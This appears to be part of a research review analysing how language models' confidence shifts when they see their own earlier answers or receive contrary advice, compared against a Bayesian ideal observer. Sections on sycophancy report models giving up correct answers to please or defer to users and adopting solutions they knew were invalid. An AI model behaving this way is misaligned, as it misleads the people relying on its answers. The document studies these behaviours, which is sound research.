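When Gemma saw its earlier answer, it still processed the question rather than just copying the letter. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task that Gemma performs perfectly, choosing which of two two-digit numbers is even. In some trials they replaced its answer with the wrong one. If Gemma were only copying, it would keep a wrong answer as often as a right one. It changed the answer in 74.5% of trials when shown the wrong one, but in only 8.8% when shown its own.

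This result rules out pure copying, but the visible letter may still influence the answer by itself. Gemma kept the wrong number in about a quarter of the trials, although it never gets this task wrong on its own. Advice that endorsed the wrong number may explain some of these cases. The task is also so easy that a planted error is obvious, and a model may rely more on the letter when it is uncertain.

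Another possibility is that models rely more on text in the prompt than on knowledge stored in their weights. The visible answer is in the prompt, while the latitude of a real city is not. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and listed 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma answered 76% of these questions correctly, about the same as with real cities. It still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2%) than when it was hidden (33.2%).

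The bias therefore occurs even when the facts are in the prompt, though it may have been somewhat weaker. The main text reports no significant difference from the original experiment, but a figure caption describes the bias as significantly lower. The control also leaves an imbalance, because reading one letter is much easier than finding the right entry among 400.

In the last control, the second prompt attributed the first answer to another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The model changed the answer 31.3% of the time when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was visible, which is not a significant difference. This is the best evidence that the effect depends on whether the model takes the answer to be its own. Anchoring, a pull towards any visible answer, would have occurred regardless of the answer's source.

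The comparison is weaker because the new prompt also included a remark that the other model's accuracy was unknown, whereas the original prompt gave no information about the accuracy of Gemma's own answers. This remark could have made the answer seem less reliable. A cleaner control would use the same remark in both prompts or state the same accuracy for both sources.

### The same answer in another speaker's message

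Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the role of authorship more directly. They gave a model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. In one version the answer appeared in the assistant's message, as if the model had written it, and in the other it appeared in the user's message. They measured confidence with the token probability P(True) and also had the model state its confidence, either as a percentage or as one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", which they converted to equally spaced numbers.

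The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own. The first four rows are averages over six open models.

| Questions | P(True) | Percentage | Phrase |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| MMLU without listed options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
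| MMLU, GPT-5.2 only | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

The size of the effect varied widely between models. On MMLU, authorship raised stated confidence by 35 percentage points for Qwen3 30B but by only 1.5 for Llama 3.1 70B. Results for GPT-5.2, the newest model in either study, suggest that the effect persists in models released after early 2025.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an ownership bias. It is related to the choice-supportive bias in the latitude experiment, but an answer only has to appear in the assistant's message to cause it, whether or not the model preferred that answer. On MMLU, the researchers placed each of a question's four options in the assistant's message in turn, so at least three of the four "own" answers were not the model's choice.

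The request for a percentage referred to "your answer" when the answer was in the assistant's message and to "the answer" otherwise, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect comes from the word "your" rather than the answer's position. In the latitude control, the printed changes are all in the user's instructions, and the answer apparently stayed in the assistant's message. Telling the model that another model had written the answer was enough to remove the bias there, so position can't be the whole explanation.

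### Does presenting the answer as the user's correct the bias?

The ownership experiment suggests a simple remedy, moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking for its confidence. This requires no training or access to the logits. On MMLU, it lowered the ECE by an average of 10 points for P(True), 18 for percentages and 26 for phrases.

Presenting an answer as the user's could replace one bias with another, because models can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with the user at the expense of accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues argue that sycophancy would raise confidence in the user's answers, whereas they found lower confidence. Any sycophancy was therefore not the stronger effect, but if it was present, the true ownership bias is larger than the measured one.

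The experiment also gave the model little reason to defer to the user, because the user's message introduced "a multiple-choice question (with answer)" without claiming that the user believed the answer. The result might differ if the user wrote "I'm sure it's B". To separate the two effects, researchers could attribute the same answer to an anonymous exam candidate, using identical wording. Higher confidence in the user's answer than in the candidate's would indicate deference.

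Even with the remedy, models were far too confident. Only one of the four options can be right, so the confidences should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, they added up to 198–315% when the answers appeared as the model's own and 135–243% when the answers appeared as the user's.

These totals also suggest that much of the improvement comes from lowering every number. For stated percentages, they imply an average confidence of about 79% in the model's "own" answers and 61% in the user's, when 25% of the options were right. Subtracting $\delta$ from every confidence improves the Brier score by

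$$2\delta g - \delta^2$$

where $g$ is the average overconfidence before the change. With $\delta = 0.18$ and $g = 0.54$, the improvement is about 0.16. The actual improvement was 0.195, so a uniform reduction would have achieved most of it without making the model any better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Lowering confidence by 18 points helps when three quarters of the answers are wrong, but it could be too much for answers the model chose itself. If a model is right 75% of the time and states 85%, the same reduction would leave it at 67%, underconfident by 8 points. The results on tasks without listed options are more encouraging. On GSM8K the remedy lowered the ECE by 14 points for both P(True) and phrases, and by 8 for percentages. Anyone using it should still check both versions on questions with known answers, because the right adjustment depends on the model and the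 task.

### Errors that a model corrects only for others

If a model has too much confidence in text that appears as its own, it should be less likely to correct errors in it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same error either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, then let the model continue. In one example, the model's reply to "1 + 1" began with "The answer is 3", and the model stopped there without correcting it. When the user's message contained the same error, the model corrected it to 2.

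Tsui defines the blind spot as the share of this ability that is lost when the error is the model's own:

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer} \mid \text{error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 20% of the same errors when they appear in its own reply, its blind spot is 75%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning. It was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

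The figure is a poor guide to how many real mistakes the remedy would catch, because Tsui inserted errors that the models might never have made. When errors that models had produced and left uncorrected were presented to them as someone else's, they corrected only 4.3% to 10.8%. A model often makes a mistake because it doesn't know the answer, and attributing the mistake to someone else doesn't give it that knowledge.

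The cause may be the training data. In each collection of example answers for training ordinary assistants that Tsui examined, the median example contained no words such as "Wait" or "However". In two large collections of reasoning examples, the medians were 30 and 170. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, and training on 5,306 examples of corrected errors reduced it by 76%. A model trained on answers that rarely contain reversals may continue its own answer without reversing it, whatever its confidence.

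However, the two versions of this test differ in more than authorship. When the error is in the user's message, the model begins a new turn and is expected to respond, but when the error is in its own reply, the model is in the middle of a turn and may be most likely to stop. Tsui therefore limits the claim to conversational role rather than authorship. The latitude experiment avoids this problem because Gemma begins a new turn whether or not its earlier answer is visible.

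### Models that judge what they have chosen

A model may also favour its choice when there is no correct answer. Zhuang, Cao and colleagues tested this in *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators* (2025). They had one instance of a model choose between two job candidates, each with three good, three bad and three neutral characteristics. They then told a second instance which candidate the first had chosen, and it explained the neutral characteristics of both. GPT-4o rated how favourable each explanation was, from −5 to 5.

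Since the researchers assigned the characteristics at random, the models should have described neutral ones similarly for both candidates. Most of the 19 models described the chosen candidate's neutral characteristics favourably or neutrally, and all of them described the rejected candidate's unfavourably. When the researchers changed "was chosen" to "was chosen by you" in the prompt, the average rating rose from 2.3 to 3.5 for the chosen candidate and fell from −1.6 to −2.3 for the rejected one.

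The bias grows when the words "by you" tell the model that the choice was its own, which is consistent with the latitude control. But the bias was already large without those words. A reader who learns that an employer chose one candidate might reasonably look for merit in that person's neutral characteristics, so part of the gap may come from knowing that a candidate was chosen, not from having made the choice. The effect of "by you" is also less certain than its reported significance suggests, because the standard error printed for the 2.3 is 2.09, which is too large for that significance unless it is a mislabeled standard deviation.

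The study included 284 people, most of whom had a university degree or were studying for one. On average, they rated the characteristics of the option they had chosen at 2.11 and those of the other option at −2.17. Many of the models had a smaller gap between the two ratings.

The same study includes a test closer to the original research on people. Each model chose between two options in each of five pairs, with ten features per option, and then matched each feature to its option. Most of the 17 models matched good features more accurately for the options they had chosen than for those they had rejected, even though the whole list was still in the conversation. Larger models within a family usually had less bias, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had no significant bias.

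Zhuang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation*, repeated the memory test and tried to remove the bias by training. For good features, the gap between chosen and rejected options was 32 points for GPT-4o-mini, 12 for GPT-4o, 7 for Qwen3 235B and 6 for DeepSeek-R1. They fine-tuned each model on 2,500 examples of judging options by their stated features, whether or not the model had chosen them. After this, the gap fell to between 1 and 3 points for the three larger models, but GPT-4o-mini favoured the rejected options by 7 points. Prompts were less reliable, and prompting DeepSeek-R1 for counterfactual reasoning increased its gap from 6 to 49 points.

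### A different bias from the human one

In psychology, choice-supportive bias mainly concerns memory. People who have chosen between two apartments may later remember the one they took as having advantages that belonged to the other. They may do this to avoid regret, or to reduce the discomfort of having conflicting beliefs about a decision.

Gemma's choice-supportive bias is a change in the probability it assigns to its answer, whereas the human bias of the same name is a distortion of memory. The second prompt repeats the question and both options in full, so Gemma has nothing to misremember, and the options are latitudes, which have no good or bad features. The feature test with 17 models is closer to the human bias, though even there the models could consult the original list.

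Kumaran and colleagues find a closer human parallel in an experiment by Jazayeri and Movshon, in which people watched a field of moving dots. They first decided which side of a reference line the dots were heading towards, then estimated the exact direction. Their estimates shifted away from the line, towards the side they had just chosen. One explanation is that people treat a decision as settled and ignore the alternatives they have rejected. This saves effort and keeps later judgments consistent with earlier ones, but makes those later judgments somewhat less accurate.

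Kumaran and colleagues propose a similar drive for self-consistency in Gemma. They also suggest a mechanism, in which the visible answer serves as a proxy for the evidence that produced it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest nearly the same explanation for their own results, that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that its confidence in that answer was not low.

A more modest explanation is that speakers in text often stay consistent. Someone who has just said "b" usually says "b" again, and a program trained to predict text would learn this pattern. It would predict less consistency between two different speakers, which fits the finding that the bias disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model. If so, the bias requires no drive and no judgment about evidence, and base models should show it too. A two-turn experiment with them could help distinguish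 the explanations.

### Is a model's own answer evidence?

A model may be right to trust its earlier answer, because that answer is the product of earlier work. This depends on what information the answer contains that the model can't work out again. Calling the effect a "bias" assumes that the model should ignore the answer.

In the latitude experiment, Gemma answered immediately, without any written reasoning. Its answer $A$ was a random draw from probabilities that depended only on the logits $x$. Given those logits, the draw itself says nothing more about the city:

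$$P(\text{b is correct} \mid x, A = \text{b}) = P(\text{b is correct} \mid x)$$

At the second turn, Gemma sees the same question and can compute similar logits again. It sometimes changes its answer when its first one is hidden, which shows that the repetition is imperfect, so the first answer might be useful as additional evidence on some questions.

But that can't justify a large rise in average confidence, because the first answers are equally accurate whether or not the model sees them. Gemma 3 12B had an ECE of 0.09 before the second turn, so its average confidence was at most 9 points too low. A rise of 21 points would leave it overconfident by at least 12. Gemma 3 27B, with an ECE of 0.06 and a rise of 14 points, would be overconfident by at least about 8. This argument doesn't apply to GPT-4o, because its ECE of 0.14 was as large as the rise, and its initial confidence could have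 been low enough for the rise to improve its calibration.

The control with another model's answer weakens the objection for Gemma. Another model's answer is partly independent evidence because it may reflect information that Gemma lacks, so it should count for more than an answer Gemma can largely reproduce. Yet Gemma became less likely to switch only when the answer was labelled as its own.

The objection is much stronger for reasoning models, whose answers can depend on a long calculation that the second prompt omits. Suppose a model would give "b" a probability of 60% at first sight, and its reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time, independently of that first impression. If it later sees only that it answered "b", its confidence should be

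$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 0.93$$

A rise from 60% to 93% would then be correct. If the model reasons again before its final answer, the earlier answer still counts as an extra sample. Some of o1-preview's tendency to keep a visible answer may therefore be reasonable, but we can't tell how much without its logits.

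## How far contrary advice moves a model's confidence

A model's own earlier answer usually contains little new information, but advice from another source can contain a lot, so some change in confidence is reasonable. To judge whether Gemma's confidence changed too much, Kumaran and colleagues calculated what an ideal observer would conclude from the same advice.

### The ideal observer

Suppose a model has confidence $p$ in option B of a two-option question, and an adviser who is right with probability $a$ recommends A. If B is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has probability $1-a$. If A is correct, the adviser is right, which has probability $a$. Bayes' rule weights each case by how probable it was beforehand, so the new confidence in B is

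$$p_{\text{contrary}} = \frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)a}$$

If the adviser recommends B instead, $a$ and $1-a$ change places:

$$p_{\text{supporting}} = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)(1-a)}$$

If a model has 0.80 confidence in its answer and an adviser is 70% accurate, contrary advice should lower the model's confidence to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 0.63. Supporting advice should raise it to 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 0.90. The table shows the ideal confidence for the same model with other advisers.

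| Adviser's accuracy | After contrary advice | After supporting advice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| 70% | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 80% | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 90% | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 |

An adviser with 50% accuracy is guessing, so its advice should change nothing.

Confidence falls by 17 points after contrary advice from the 70% adviser but rises by only 10 after supporting advice, although the two pieces of advice are equally strong evidence. This is easier to see in log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. In log-odds, Bayes' rule is just addition:

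$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{p}{1-p} \pm \log\frac{a}{1-a}$$

If an ideal observer has a confidence of 0.80, or log-odds of 1.39, advice from someone who is right 70% of the time shifts the log-odds by 0.85 in either direction, to 0.54 or 2.23. In probabilities, confidence falls to 0.63 or rises to 0.90. The fall is larger than the rise because confidence was already close to its ceiling of 1, so raw changes in confidence can mislead. In Gemma 3 12B, contrary advice lowered confidence in the first choice by 0.48 relative to masked advice, while supporting advice raised it by 0.09, but an ideal observer would also show some of that difference.

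### Changes larger than the ideal

Kumaran and colleagues divided each observed change in confidence by the change the ideal observer would make. A ratio of 1 means the model changed its confidence by the right amount. The table covers trials in which the model could not see its first answer, so the choice-supportive bias does not affect the results.

| Model | Contrary advice | Supporting advice |
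| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.58 | 1.10 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.40 | 1.26 |
| GPT-4o | 2.44 | 1.08 |

If the ratio of 2.58 applied to the example, contrary advice from an adviser who is right 70% of the time would lower confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37 instead of 0.63. The model would switch to an option it should still consider less likely. A fall to 0.37 would be correct if the adviser were right 87% of the time.

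This is only an illustration, because the ratio depends on the adviser's accuracy. A fall in confidence from 0.80 to 0.50 is 4.1 times the ideal change for an adviser with 60% accuracy, but only 0.6 times the ideal for one with 90% accuracy. If the adviser is always right, the ideal confidence is 0, so the ratio cannot exceed 1. At 50% accuracy, the ideal change is zero and the ratio is undefined. The published figures combine trials with different accuracies, and Kumaran and colleagues do not state whether they are means or medians. The figures show that the models overreacted, but they are a poor predictor of how a model will respond to a particular adviser.

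### When Gemma changes its answer

The points at which Gemma switches answers provide a more direct test, which also covers the case where the adviser is guessing. An ideal observer that chooses the more probable option switches when its new confidence is below 0.50. By the formula for contrary advice, this happens when $p(1-a) < (1-p)a$, which simplifies to $p < a$, so the observer should follow the adviser only if the adviser is more likely to be right than the observer is.

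Kumaran and colleagues tested this on 10,000 questions per condition, again with the first answer hidden. They focused on advisers with 50% to 70% accuracy, because Gemma nearly always switched when the adviser was more accurate than that. The last column shows the initial confidence below which Gemma switched more than half the time.

| Adviser's accuracy | Ideal threshold | Gemma 3 12B's threshold |
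| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

An ideal observer would have Gemma's thresholds if the advisers were right 77%, 92% and 96% of the time. Gemma therefore treated a guesser as a fairly good source and a mediocre source as an excellent one. The result for the guesser is the clearest evidence of overreaction in the study, because the advice had no value and the prompt included a note that 50% was random chance.

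The thresholds also show that Gemma overreacts far more in some cases than the average ratio suggests. When Gemma switches half the time, its two options are about equally likely, so its confidence in the first choice must have fallen to around 0.50. With the 60% adviser, Gemma switched half the time on answers that started at 0.92. The ideal observer would have lowered its confidence in them only to 0.88, so Gemma's drop was about twelve times as large as it should have been.

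The switching rate dropped steeply around each threshold, a pattern Kumaran and colleagues describe as cliff-like. Gemma's thresholds are in the wrong places, but the steepness is not itself a fault. An ideal observer that always chooses the more probable option has an even steeper drop, since it always switches below the threshold and never above it.

Gemma relied more on advisers who were more accurate, as it should, and was less likely to abandon answers it was more confident in. It seems to use the relevant information but give the advice too much weight.

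### The two biases together

When the model can see its first answer, the choice-supportive bias raises its confidence while contrary advice lowers it too far. The table shows the model's confidence in its first choice minus the ideal observer's, so positive values mean overconfidence.

| Model | Masked advice, answer hidden | Contrary advice, answer hidden | Contrary advice, answer visible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
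| Gemma 3 12B | 0.00 | −0.30 | +0.09 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −0.08 | −0.34 | +0.01 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | −0.31 | −0.25 |

After the same contrary advice, Gemma 3 12B was underconfident when its answer was hidden and slightly overconfident when its answer was visible. GPT-4o was underconfident in both cases, because seeing its answer raised its confidence by only 6 points. The only data for o1-preview are switching rates, which resemble Gemma's more than GPT-4o's. After contrary advice, o1-preview changed 82% of its hidden answers and 36% of its visible ones.

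Gemma 3 27B's score is almost zero, but the model may still have weighed the advice incorrectly, because positive and negative errors can cancel. An ideal observer has no confidence left in its first answer after contrary advice from a perfect adviser, so any confidence the model keeps counts as overconfidence, which could offset underconfidence after weaker advice. Two opposite biases can also produce a good average in one set of prompts and a bad one in another. If a developer removed only the choice-supportive bias, for instance by hiding the model's earlier answer, Gemma 3 27B would go from nearly correct on average to 34 points underconfident.

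The effects of contrary advice and of a model seeing its own answer can't simply be added. Seeing its answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence by 0.21 when the advice was masked but by 0.39 when the advice was contrary. Confidence has less room to rise when it is already high. For example, adding 2 to the log-odds raises a confidence of 0.90 to 0.99, but it raises one of 0.40 to 0.83.

Kumaran and colleagues nevertheless subtracted the fixed 0.21 from every change in confidence to estimate how Gemma 3 12B weighed contrary advice when its answer was visible, and got a ratio of 2.0. This correction is rough because confidence cannot exceed 1, so an answer that starts at 0.80 could not have risen by 0.21. The 2.0 is therefore weaker evidence than the ratios measured with the answer hidden.

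### Is the ideal observer a fair standard?

In the trials with contrary advice, the fictitious adviser disagreed with Gemma on every question. It was therefore right only when Gemma was wrong, about a quarter of the time, regardless of the accuracy stated in the prompt. For this reason, the switching rates do not show how much advice from a real source would help or harm accuracy. But each question was presented separately, so Gemma could not detect the mismatch between the adviser's stated and actual accuracy. If Gemma had discounted the stated accuracy, it should have moved less than the ideal observer, not more.

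The formula also assumes that the adviser's mistakes are independent of the model's, which is doubtful because the prompt describes the adviser as trained on exactly the same data. Suppose that the model is right on 80% of certain questions and the adviser on 70%. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 6% of the questions. If both are wrong on 12% instead, the model alone is right on 18% and the adviser alone on 8%. Contrary advice should then lower the model's confidence to 0.18 / 0.26, or 0.69, rather than 0.63, so the overreaction would be worse than it appears. Shared mistakes have the opposite effect if the adviser is more accurate than the model, because a disagreement is then stronger evidence that the model is wrong.

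An ideal observer's final confidence also depends on its initial confidence, so a larger fall could be justified if Gemma's initial 0.80 was too high. But a fall to 0.37 after contrary advice from an adviser with 70% accuracy would be justified only if answers given 0.80 confidence were right just 57% of the time. That would be 23 points of overconfidence, compared with an average error of 9 points after calibration. No error in the initial confidence could justify moving towards the guesser's answer.

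It's harder to rule out that the message hints at the right answer. The prompt included an invitation to change the answer, which people often offer to someone who has made a mistake. The prompts with masked advice contained the same invitation, and Gemma 3 12B's average confidence did not fall with those prompts, so the invitation alone can't explain the result. But people seldom report a random guess without a reason, so a model trained on human text might treat a reported answer as worth considering. An experiment could test this by telling the model that a coin toss had selected the option.

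GPT-4o's confidence fell by 0.15 even when the advice was masked, which equals half of its underconfidence after contrary advice. The ratio of 2.44 includes this drop, so it overstates how strongly GPT-4o responded to the advice itself. For the same reason, its ratio of 1.08 for supporting advice is probably too low. Gemma 3 12B had no such drop, so its result is better evidence of how advice affects confidence.

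All these results concern confidence computed from token probabilities. The confidence a model states in its answer can behave differently, so it might fall more or less after contrary advice than the ratios suggest.

### A later test with stated accuracies

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest later test, though on much smaller models. Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, which both reason before answering, were given four-option MMLU questions. Each prompt described an independent predictor with a stated accuracy that, when wrong, picks one of the three incorrect options at random. The prompt then named the option the predictor had chosen. This setup removes the doubt about shared mistakes and doesn't invite the model to change an earlier answer.

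With accuracy $r$, the predictor names a given option with probability $r$ if that option is correct and $(1-r)/3$ if it is not. The ideal change in the option's log-odds is therefore

$$\log\frac{r}{(1-r)/3} = \log\frac{3r}{1-r}$$

Chance is now 25%, so a predictor with 25% accuracy should ideally leave the probability of the option it names unchanged, and a less accurate one should lower it. Guo and colleagues sampled 200 responses to each of 200 questions at each level of predictor accuracy and measured how often the model chose the named option.

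| Stated accuracy | Ideal change in log-odds | Gemma 4 E2B | Qwen 3.5 2B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | −1.85 | +1.52 | +2.53 |
| 25% | 0.00 | +1.59 | +2.70 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +1.61 | +2.89 |
| 75% | +2.20 | +1.68 | +3.30 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +1.91 | +3.99 |
| 99% | +5.69 | +1.95 | +4.31 |

Both models moved strongly towards the option suggested by a predictor with chance-level accuracy. Gemma chose that option in 49% of responses without the advice and 72% with it, and Qwen's rate rose from 49% to 85%. Gemma 3 12B responded similarly to the guesser in the latitude experiment.

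At high accuracies, the same models moved too little. An ideal observer would choose the option named by the 99% predictor in about 98% of responses if the options' initial probabilities were evenly spread from 0 to 1, as Guo and colleagues intended. Gemma chose it in 76% and Qwen in 95%. The method can't measure very large changes in log-odds with 200 responses per question, which exaggerates the shortfall in the last row, but Gemma's 76% is clearly too low.

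Whether a model overreacts to advice can therefore depend on the adviser's accuracy. The two small models responded much more to the existence of a suggestion than to its stated reliability. Gemma 3 12B, by contrast, had thresholds corresponding to log-odds of about 1.2, 2.4 and 3.2 for advisers with 50%, 60% and 70% accuracy. It overreacted to the 50% adviser, which was only guessing, and then increased its response too quickly as accuracy rose.

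The small models could move away from an option when the prompt ruled it out. When the prompt said that a professor "thinks the answer is not (X)", the average change was −3.1 for Qwen and −1.5 for Gemma. But the models did not treat a suggestion from a predictor with 5% accuracy as evidence against the suggested option. They even moved slightly towards the option suggested by "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", by 0.44 on average.

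### Is contrary advice special?

Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the models they tested are especially sensitive to contradiction, because the ratio was well above 1 for contrary advice but not for supporting advice. They contrast this with confirmation bias, the human tendency to give extra weight to information that agrees with a choice already made. They found no such extra weight when the first answer was hidden. When it was visible, confidence was already mostly above 0.9, which left little room for supporting advice to raise it, so the experiment can't show whether the models gave that advice extra weight.

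Some of the published difference between the ratios for contrary and supporting advice could come from measuring changes in confidence as probabilities. Supporting advice can raise confidence from 0.80 by at most 0.20, which limits its ratio to 1.9 for a 70% adviser, while the limit for contrary advice is 4.8. A model that changed its log-odds by twice the correct amount, whether the advice agreed or disagreed with it, would have ratios of 2.2 for contrary advice and 1.5 for supporting advice in this example. With a 90% adviser, the ratios would be 1.5 and 1.1.

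Describing the response as sensitivity to criticism is also a problem. When the first answer was hidden, Gemma's input did not show that the advice contradicted it. The message only recommended one option, and the advice was contrary because Gemma's own knowledge favoured the other.

Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation that does not require a special response to contradiction. They propose that advice changes a model's log-odds according to

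$$\text{new log-odds} = w \times \text{initial log-odds} + t$$

where $t$ is the push from the advice and $w$ is the weight the model keeps on its initial view. An ideal observer has $w = 1$. In nine models answering arithmetic questions, Kawada and Kellis measured weights from 0.20 to 0.65.

Giving too little weight to a model's initial log-odds makes contrary advice look more powerful than supporting advice. Suppose a model with 0.80 confidence halves its initial log-odds and then applies the correct push for a 70% adviser, which is 0.85. Contrary advice would lower its confidence to 0.46, twice the ideal fall, and supporting advice would raise it only to 0.82. Applying Gemma 3 12B's ratios of 2.58 and 1.10 to the same example gives 0.37 after contrary advice and 0.91 after supporting advice. A weight of 0.65 and a push of 1.45 would produce both numbers, so on this account Gemma would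 be giving too little weight to its initial confidence and too much to the advice.

Kumaran and colleagues did not test this possible reading of the results. Gemma 3 12B kept its average confidence when the advice was masked, so the reading requires the model to reduce the weight on its initial view only when it receives advice. Guo and colleagues' results are also evidence against it. They attributed suggestions to a professor, a friend or a dog, and found that the average change in log-odds was about the same whether the model had initially given the suggested option a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Their estimates correspond to weights on the initial view between 0.9 and 1.1. Suggestions that contradicted those models therefore had no more effect than suggestions that agreed with them.

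The two studies used different tasks and methods. Kawada and Kellis read the probability of an answer directly, while Guo and colleagues counted answers after the model had reasoned. Plotting the latitude results in log-odds against initial confidence, separately for each adviser, would show which description fits Gemma 3 12B.

### The relation to sycophancy

Kumaran and colleagues also distinguish the overreaction from sycophancy. They expect a sycophantic model to overweight both agreement and disagreement, but they found that the models mainly overweighted disagreement. They add that Gemma resisted advice when it was confident, and that seeing its own answer made it much more resistant.

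These arguments don't rule out sycophancy as a cause. The unequal ratios are partly a matter of scale, and a deferential model might still defer less when it is sure. The visible answer's effect shows only that sycophancy can't be the sole bias. Kumaran and colleagues themselves suggest that reinforcement learning from human feedback may make models too deferential to other agents, and they propose testing models trained without it.

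Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that sycophancy and in-context updating are closely related. In their view, a model that adopts a user's false belief is mostly treating it like any other claim in the prompt, but giving it more weight than the evidence justifies. They took questions that Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) had answered correctly, and added a claim that a wrong option was right. Apparently credible outside sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models also followed a source more often as its stated accuracy rose, so this part of the latitude result extends to newer and larger models.

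Shapira and colleagues then told the models that only an independent grader would see the answer. If a model agrees to please the user, it should agree less when the user can't see its reply. The claim had about the same effect whether or not the user would see the answer. This is evidence that the models weren't deliberately trying to win approval, though a habit of agreement learned in training might persist whoever reads the answer.

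The researchers also tried to separate agreement with mistaken users from acceptance of reliable corrections in two smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They identified 1,000 weights that supported agreement with a mistaken user and set them to zero. The models then followed mistaken users less often, but they also accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the selected weights were the same. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours share only some of their mechanisms.

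Resistance to advice can also go too far. On a set of questions that included some the models had initially got wrong, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time. The rates rose to 27% and 98% when the suggestion came from a source described as trustworthy. Opus 5's resistance makes it harder to correct as well as harder to mislead. These rates don't show which model is closer to the ideal observer, because they don't account for the models' initial confidence. A model that is 99% sure of its answer, for example, should reject contrary advice from a source that is right 90% of the time.

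A model may even follow advice that it can recognise as wrong. Kawada and Kellis asked models to check a proposed solution to a logic problem in one trial and to answer the problem with that solution available in another. The models adopted 93% to 100% of the invalid solutions they had correctly rejected when checking them. Lack of knowledge can't explain the overreaction in these cases, and asking the model to check the advice separately would reveal the mistake.

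### Evidence of too little change

Other studies give models relevant data or statements instead of advice, and not all of them find overreaction. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) reports that models generally violate Bayes' rule when new information appears in the prompt, but a violation can mean updating too much or too little.

Two studies found that models can overreact to new evidence. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), models chose which experiments to run next as results came in, and all of them overreacted to those results on every dataset. The study ruled out the opposite explanation for their weak performance, that they clung to prior knowledge and ignored the data. *BayesBench* (2026) tested seven open models on evidence that accumulated over several turns. In a task about coins, larger models could move towards extreme predictions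 while the correct probability remained moderate.

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) tested models that had only been pre-trained and found that, by contrast, all of them changed their probabilities by less than Bayes' rule requires. Larger models followed the rule more consistently, with a correlation of 0.91 between consistency and the logarithm of model size. The changes may have been small because the statements used as evidence were much less probable as text than the hypotheses they bore on.

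The contrast between these models and the post-trained Gemma only weakly supports the suggestion that post-training causes the overreaction, because the two experiments also used different tasks. A base model asked to judge evidence has no adviser to defer to. A proper comparison would give the same advice to the base and post-trained versions of one model.

Even a model that responds correctly to one piece of evidence may combine several badly. Since Bayes' rule adds log-odds, the order of independent pieces of evidence should not matter. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) tested this by having models judge a defendant's guilt over three rounds. Their judgments correlated moderately with the Bayesian result, but the probability of conviction fell sharply when weak evidence followed strong evidence. Order still affected the judgments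 when the prompt told the models to follow Bayes' rule.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) followed models through longer games in which they had to infer hidden information. The models updated their beliefs in an approximately Bayesian way in the early rounds, but their later updates were smaller and less accurate. The latitude experiment measures the response to a single piece of advice, so its ratios may not apply to the tenth piece of advice in a long conversation.

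## When models abandon correct answers in conversation

The advisers in the latitude experiment came with a stated accuracy, but users seldom say how accurate they are. They write "are you sure?" or "no, it's C", send a paragraph of argument, or repeat themselves. To judge whether a model was wrong to change its answer, an evaluator has to work out how much change the message justified.

### How much a challenge should change

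If a model has confidence $p$ in its answer, Bayes' rule gives its new confidence after a challenge as

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{answer right})}{P(\text{challenge} \mid \text{answer wrong})}$$

A user who asks only "are you sure?" offers no alternative answer and no reason to doubt the first one. If users ask this after every answer, the question is equally likely whether the answer is right or wrong, so the model's confidence should not change. If they ask it twice as often after wrong answers as after right ones, a confidence of 0.80 should fall to 0.67, and the model should still keep its answer. The question may also prompt a model to check its work and find an error, but then the new information comes from the check.

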